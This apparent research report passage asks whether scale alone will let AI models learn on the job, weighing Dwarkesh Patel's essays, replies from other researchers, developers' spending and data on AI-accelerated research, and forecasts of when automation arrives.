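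Success in updating weights after release would therefore fit what Branwen called the weak scaling hypothesis. It wouldn't alone refute the stronger claim, because a model with fixed weights and good notes might have learned the same job. Refuting that claim would require directly comparing models with updated weights to models with fixed weights and notes, at several sizes.

Researchers could measure the contribution of scale by changing the size of the base model and keeping the update method the same. If larger models started with higher scores but had no other advantage, as in the fine-tuning experiments in *RL's Razor*, progress would depend more on finding a better update method.

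## Evidence from workplace use and developers' choices

Workplace use can show whether models improve over months of real tasks and feedback from colleagues, whereas experiments show what they can learn from tasks that researchers have designed. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) drew on such experience in a widely read essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly a system that can do any intellectual job a person can. Patel thinks large companies haven't reorganised their work around language models mainly because the models can't learn a job as an employee does.

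### A worker who stays at five out of ten

Patel had probably spent more than a hundred hours building tools to help produce his podcast. He wanted models to turn automatic transcripts into readable text, pick out clips to post online and help him write essays. These short tasks take in and produce language, so they should suit a language model perfectly, yet he rated the results five out of ten. A new human editor might also start at five, but his editors noticed small things, thought about what his audience liked and became extremely good. The models did not improve, and all he could do was keep rewriting their instructions. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student better written instructions, which would not teach any child to play.

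His account also includes an example of a model learning. When he wrote an essay with one, the model's first few paragraphs were bad. After he rewrote a paragraph and showed it to the model, its suggestions for the next one were good. At the end of the session, it lost what it had learned about his style. Summaries didn't fully solve this, and Claude Code would often undo an optimisation he and the model had worked hard on because the summary left out the reason for it. In these cases the model learned quickly but didn't retain the lesson. The saxophone example is a different problem, because written instructions can't contain most of what a player learns.

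Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, replied that Patel could fix much of this himself. If a few rewritten paragraphs teach a model his style, he could save a collection of them and add it to the context window at the start of every session. A programmer can explain an optimisation in a code comment, where the model will see it before changing anything. Mowshowitz also thinks a hundred hours is very little compared with what employers invest in people, some of whom take years to produce more than they cost. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose reply Mowshowitz reprints, thought that simple fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would handle the podcast tasks, but that companies didn't offer this as an easy feature.

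These remedies would probably help with style, but someone has to choose the examples or set up the training. Patel's editors did the equivalent for themselves. Patel thought it sounded very hard for a model to turn his general feedback into its own practice problems. Greenblatt was more hopeful. He thought people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, much as reinforcement learning does. People judge their own work more reliably than models do and learn more from each case, but he considered these differences of degree, and AI systems were improving at both.

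Greenblatt also objected that something other than an inability to learn on the job holds models back in most useful tasks. In mid-2025, agents couldn't match three hours of a software engineer's work, usually, he thought, because they were confused or bad at acting as agents. Later progress supports him on software, since models completed much longer programming tasks even though their weights stayed fixed after release. Patel still finds models lacking in his own work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a discussion from November, he says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, but "can't be my video editor".

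Video editing is a poor test of learning, though. An editor has to watch footage and operate software by sight, and METR found that models were far worse at operating a computer by sight than at programming. A model might therefore fail at the job even if it remembered every piece of feedback. To isolate learning, Patel could give the same week's work to an agent with six months of his feedback and to a fresh copy of the same model.

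### Adoption and revenue

Patel also treats slow adoption as evidence, although figures on how many companies use AI don't include that comparison. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he calls the common explanation, that any new technology takes time to spread, "cope". Highly skilled immigrants join the economy at once, and he thinks an AI worker with the same abilities would be even easier to take on, because it could read a firm's messages and files in minutes. Knowledge workers together earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he put AI developers' revenue at roughly a ten-thousandth of what a true substitute for those workers could earn.

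The low revenue suggests that models lacked something employers pay for, though not necessarily the ability to learn. A firm may turn down an agent because it makes unpredictable mistakes, costs too much to supervise or can't use the firm's software, or because managers are used to working another way. For the same reasons, a rise in the share of firms that use agents, or profit from them, wouldn't show that agents had begun to learn on the job. A model that starts out more capable will sell better even if it doesn't improve with use.

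### Paying for one skill after another

The main argument of Patel's December essay is about the environments developers buy to train models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this spending is pointless if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, and that if they won't, AGI isn't close. People, by contrast, don't have to rehearse every piece of software they might need.

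*The data black hole at the center of AI* describes how specific these purchases are. Data companies advertise for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and consultants to write market research. Each skill requires at least hundreds of experts, who write worked examples and marking schemes and explain their reasoning.

One reply is that training a skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but says people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company. He recalls a dinner at which a biologist described judging whether dots on her slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher answered that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel objects that human workers are valuable because they can learn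 how one laboratory prepares its slides without anyone building a training process for it.

He is right about what the laboratory needs, but his examples of what developers buy are mostly skills that thousands of customers share. A developer that expected a humanlike learner in three years would still build those skills in, because it would want to sell a model that can use Excel now. Heavy spending on teaching models the habits of single firms would be better evidence for his view. Developers also have to protect themselves in case their forecasts are wrong. Mowshowitz observes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* that Anthropic invests more cautiously than Amodei's forecasts would suggest, because a company growing tenfold a year can fail if it overextends itself.

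The spending may even be a way to build a general learner. According to another of Patel's essays, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, developers are betting that training on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will teach models to make progress on an open-ended task for weeks, despite errors and ambiguity. The inefficiency of training wouldn't matter, because developers pay for training once and spread the cost over billions of sessions.

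ORBIT gives this idea some support, but its gains in Mastermind appeared only when training rewarded several attempts together. Adding more skills may therefore do little to improve learning unless the environments also reward it. Patel questions whether developers can build environments for enough kinds of work. It is easy to check whether an agent has bought the right item online, yet he thinks progress at using computers has been slow. One reason he gives is that Amazon would block a developer that sent a thousand agents through its checkout, so the developer has to build a copy of the site, which takes a lot of labour.

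### Learning from one release to the next

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argued in a reply to Patel's June essay that a model doesn't have to learn on the job if its successor learns from what it did. In *AI 2027*, a scenario he co-wrote, developers train the model on new data every week and eventually every day, with a growing share of the data coming from real work. A comment on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* applies the idea to a population of agents. Tens of thousands of copies would collect experience, work out which skills they lacked, build the training environments and update the model. They might need 1,000 times as much data as a person but still learn a new job sooner.

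If a person takes 125 working days to learn a job, the models would need 125,000 working days of experience. 10,000 copies could collect that in 12.5 days, but only if they all do much the same job. A single agent learning one firm's ledgers would need 500 years to collect that much experience. The commenter gives winning a war as an example of this limit, since nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

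Successive releases could therefore teach a model accountancy but not the details of one firm's accounts, and Patel thinks most jobs depend on such local knowledge. Even for knowledge that firms share, he expects diminishing returns, because the second thousand agents will learn less than the first thousand did. Frequent releases also make it less worthwhile to build learning into an individual model. Mowshowitz asks what would happen to what a model had learned if it reset every two months. Users would get a better model with each release, but the lasting improvement would come from the outer loop.

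### AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI developers have published figures on how much of their own research their models do. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the top tenth of researchers by usage used about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer and over $7,000 a day by the end of August.

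Both figures could rise without any model learning on the job. Anthropic released stronger models between February and August, so Claude could have led more of the work because each new version was more skilled at release. OpenAI's figure measures use, which also grows when researchers get used to agents or run more of them at once.

METR's study of Anthropic also measures skill. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It tracked a combined score from many tests, most of which have clear goals and checkable results. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year, but from October 2025 they gained about 29 a year, a ratio of 1.9. The 95% confidence interval for this ratio is 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about test difficulty give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible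 for around 80% of the current acceleration. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but its public report omits the evidence for this.

If METR is right, each generation of models is helping Anthropic build the next one sooner. This makes learning across releases more plausible, but it doesn't show that a model gets better at research over months of use at the company. Cotra suggested in 2022 that automating AI research might not require that kind of learning. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she concludes that Anthropic appears to have crossed its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress.

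Results from the companies' own projects are less impressive than the test scores. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites OpenAI's internal data and figures from Google, both of which suggest that AI handles much shorter pieces of real work than forecasters had assumed. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, cites Theo Jaffee's observation that AI hadn't fully automated even OpenAI's smaller research tasks.

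An agent could need such help because it lacks a colleague's months of experience with the project, has poor judgement, or loses track of long tasks. A company could learn more by keeping the model the same and recording whether people step in less often in an agent's third month on a project than in its first week. Some of any improvement might still come from people learning what to ask for.

### What prominent researchers think is missing

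Several well-known researchers agree with Patel that current models lack something, though their emphasis differs. Sutskever said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models generalise "dramatically worse than people", and called this very fundamental. The publication Transformer reports that he also agreed with Patel about continual learning. In the same interview, he and Patel discussed how the model being developed by Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, will learn from deployment.

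Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wants agents to learn from their own experience instead of from people. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises what he calls the big world hypothesis. Sutton argues that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's knowledge is always approximate, so the agent has to keep updating it. If he is right, no amount of training before release can replace learning afterwards. Sutton thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, and he considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He and Javed, a former student, have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously.

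LeCun has also said that scaling language models won't be enough to reach human-level AI. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, called the obstacles tractable but difficult, though he thought AGI was a decade away.

Amodei is the most prominent defender of scale among them. In a 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said his scaling hypothesis hadn't changed since 2017. As Mowshowitz paraphrases the discussion, Amodei finds it puzzling that language models don't learn as people do, but thinks it probably doesn't matter. He places in-context learning somewhere between people's short-term and long-term learning. On this view, a longer and better-used context could provide much of what Patel wants from continual learning, and the answer to this report's question would be yes on the loose reading of "scale alone". The context-window experiment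 in *EdgeBench* didn't support this, since the advantage of a larger window didn't grow as the agent worked. Amodei, Sutskever and Sutton have each co-founded a company whose plans depend on their views, so their confidence is weak evidence either way.

### Forecasts and their revision

In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person in any white-collar work. For example, after six months on the job, an AI video editor would understand his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would. He saw no obvious way to add continuous learning to language models, but thought seven years might be long enough to find one, since GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier.

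Kokotajlo gave even odds by the end of 2028. The two men disagreed little about earlier milestones, but Kokotajlo expected AI to surpass human programmers in early 2028 and then to speed up AI research so much that advances otherwise due in 2032 would come later in 2028. Greenblatt also expected AI research to become fully automated before any system could match the best people at learning on the job. In his reply to Patel, he roughly estimated that a human lifetime of thought takes perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations and that developers would soon use 10²⁷ in a training run, or over 3,000 lifetimes. A system that learned as efficiently as a person, using the same amount of computation, would therefore become vastly superhuman almost at once.

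In December 2025 Patel still found Kokotajlo's route implausible. He didn't see how automated researchers could discover humanlike learning while lacking a child's basic learning abilities, and he thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. A commenter on his essay replied that automated researchers would only have to speed up ordinary research. If 5 to 15 years of work remained, systems that did all the programming and helped interpret experiments might shorten that to one to three years.

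By November 2026 Patel had largely accepted this. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics persuaded him, because models had solved famous problems without inventing new theories. He thinks this style of work suits AI research even better, since developers care whether a method works and can test it. He hasn't withdrawn his claim that models lack basic learning abilities, but he now thinks systems without those abilities could automate the research that leads to more general systems.

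Kokotajlo's forecast has also moved earlier. In August 2026 he gave even odds that by the end of 2028 a company would prefer having only AI researchers to having the best human researchers without AI. After METR's report, he and his colleagues said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) that this would probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo says that the data inefficiency of current systems will then "melt away" fairly quickly, leaving systems that learn flexibly from all sorts of experience.

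Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, the other guest in that discussion, sees a 10% to 20% chance of such an acceleration over the next three years. He doubts that better AI could keep multiplying progress if the supply of chips and real-world data stayed fixed. His median date for full automation is 2040. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting to METR's report.

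It is possible to forecast that AI will soon learn on the job without forecasting that scale alone will produce this learning. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which a more elegant method replaces frequent retraining partway through 2027, after AI has sped up the research. If that happened, AI would soon learn on the job, but because of a new mechanism.

Automated research may also help less with learning over months than with other abilities. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel suggests judging progress by how fast a system masters an unfamiliar video game, a task that might take a person several hours. Testing whether a system is still improving in its sixth month at a job takes much longer, and automated researchers would face the same delay as developers training on Cotra's year-long samples.
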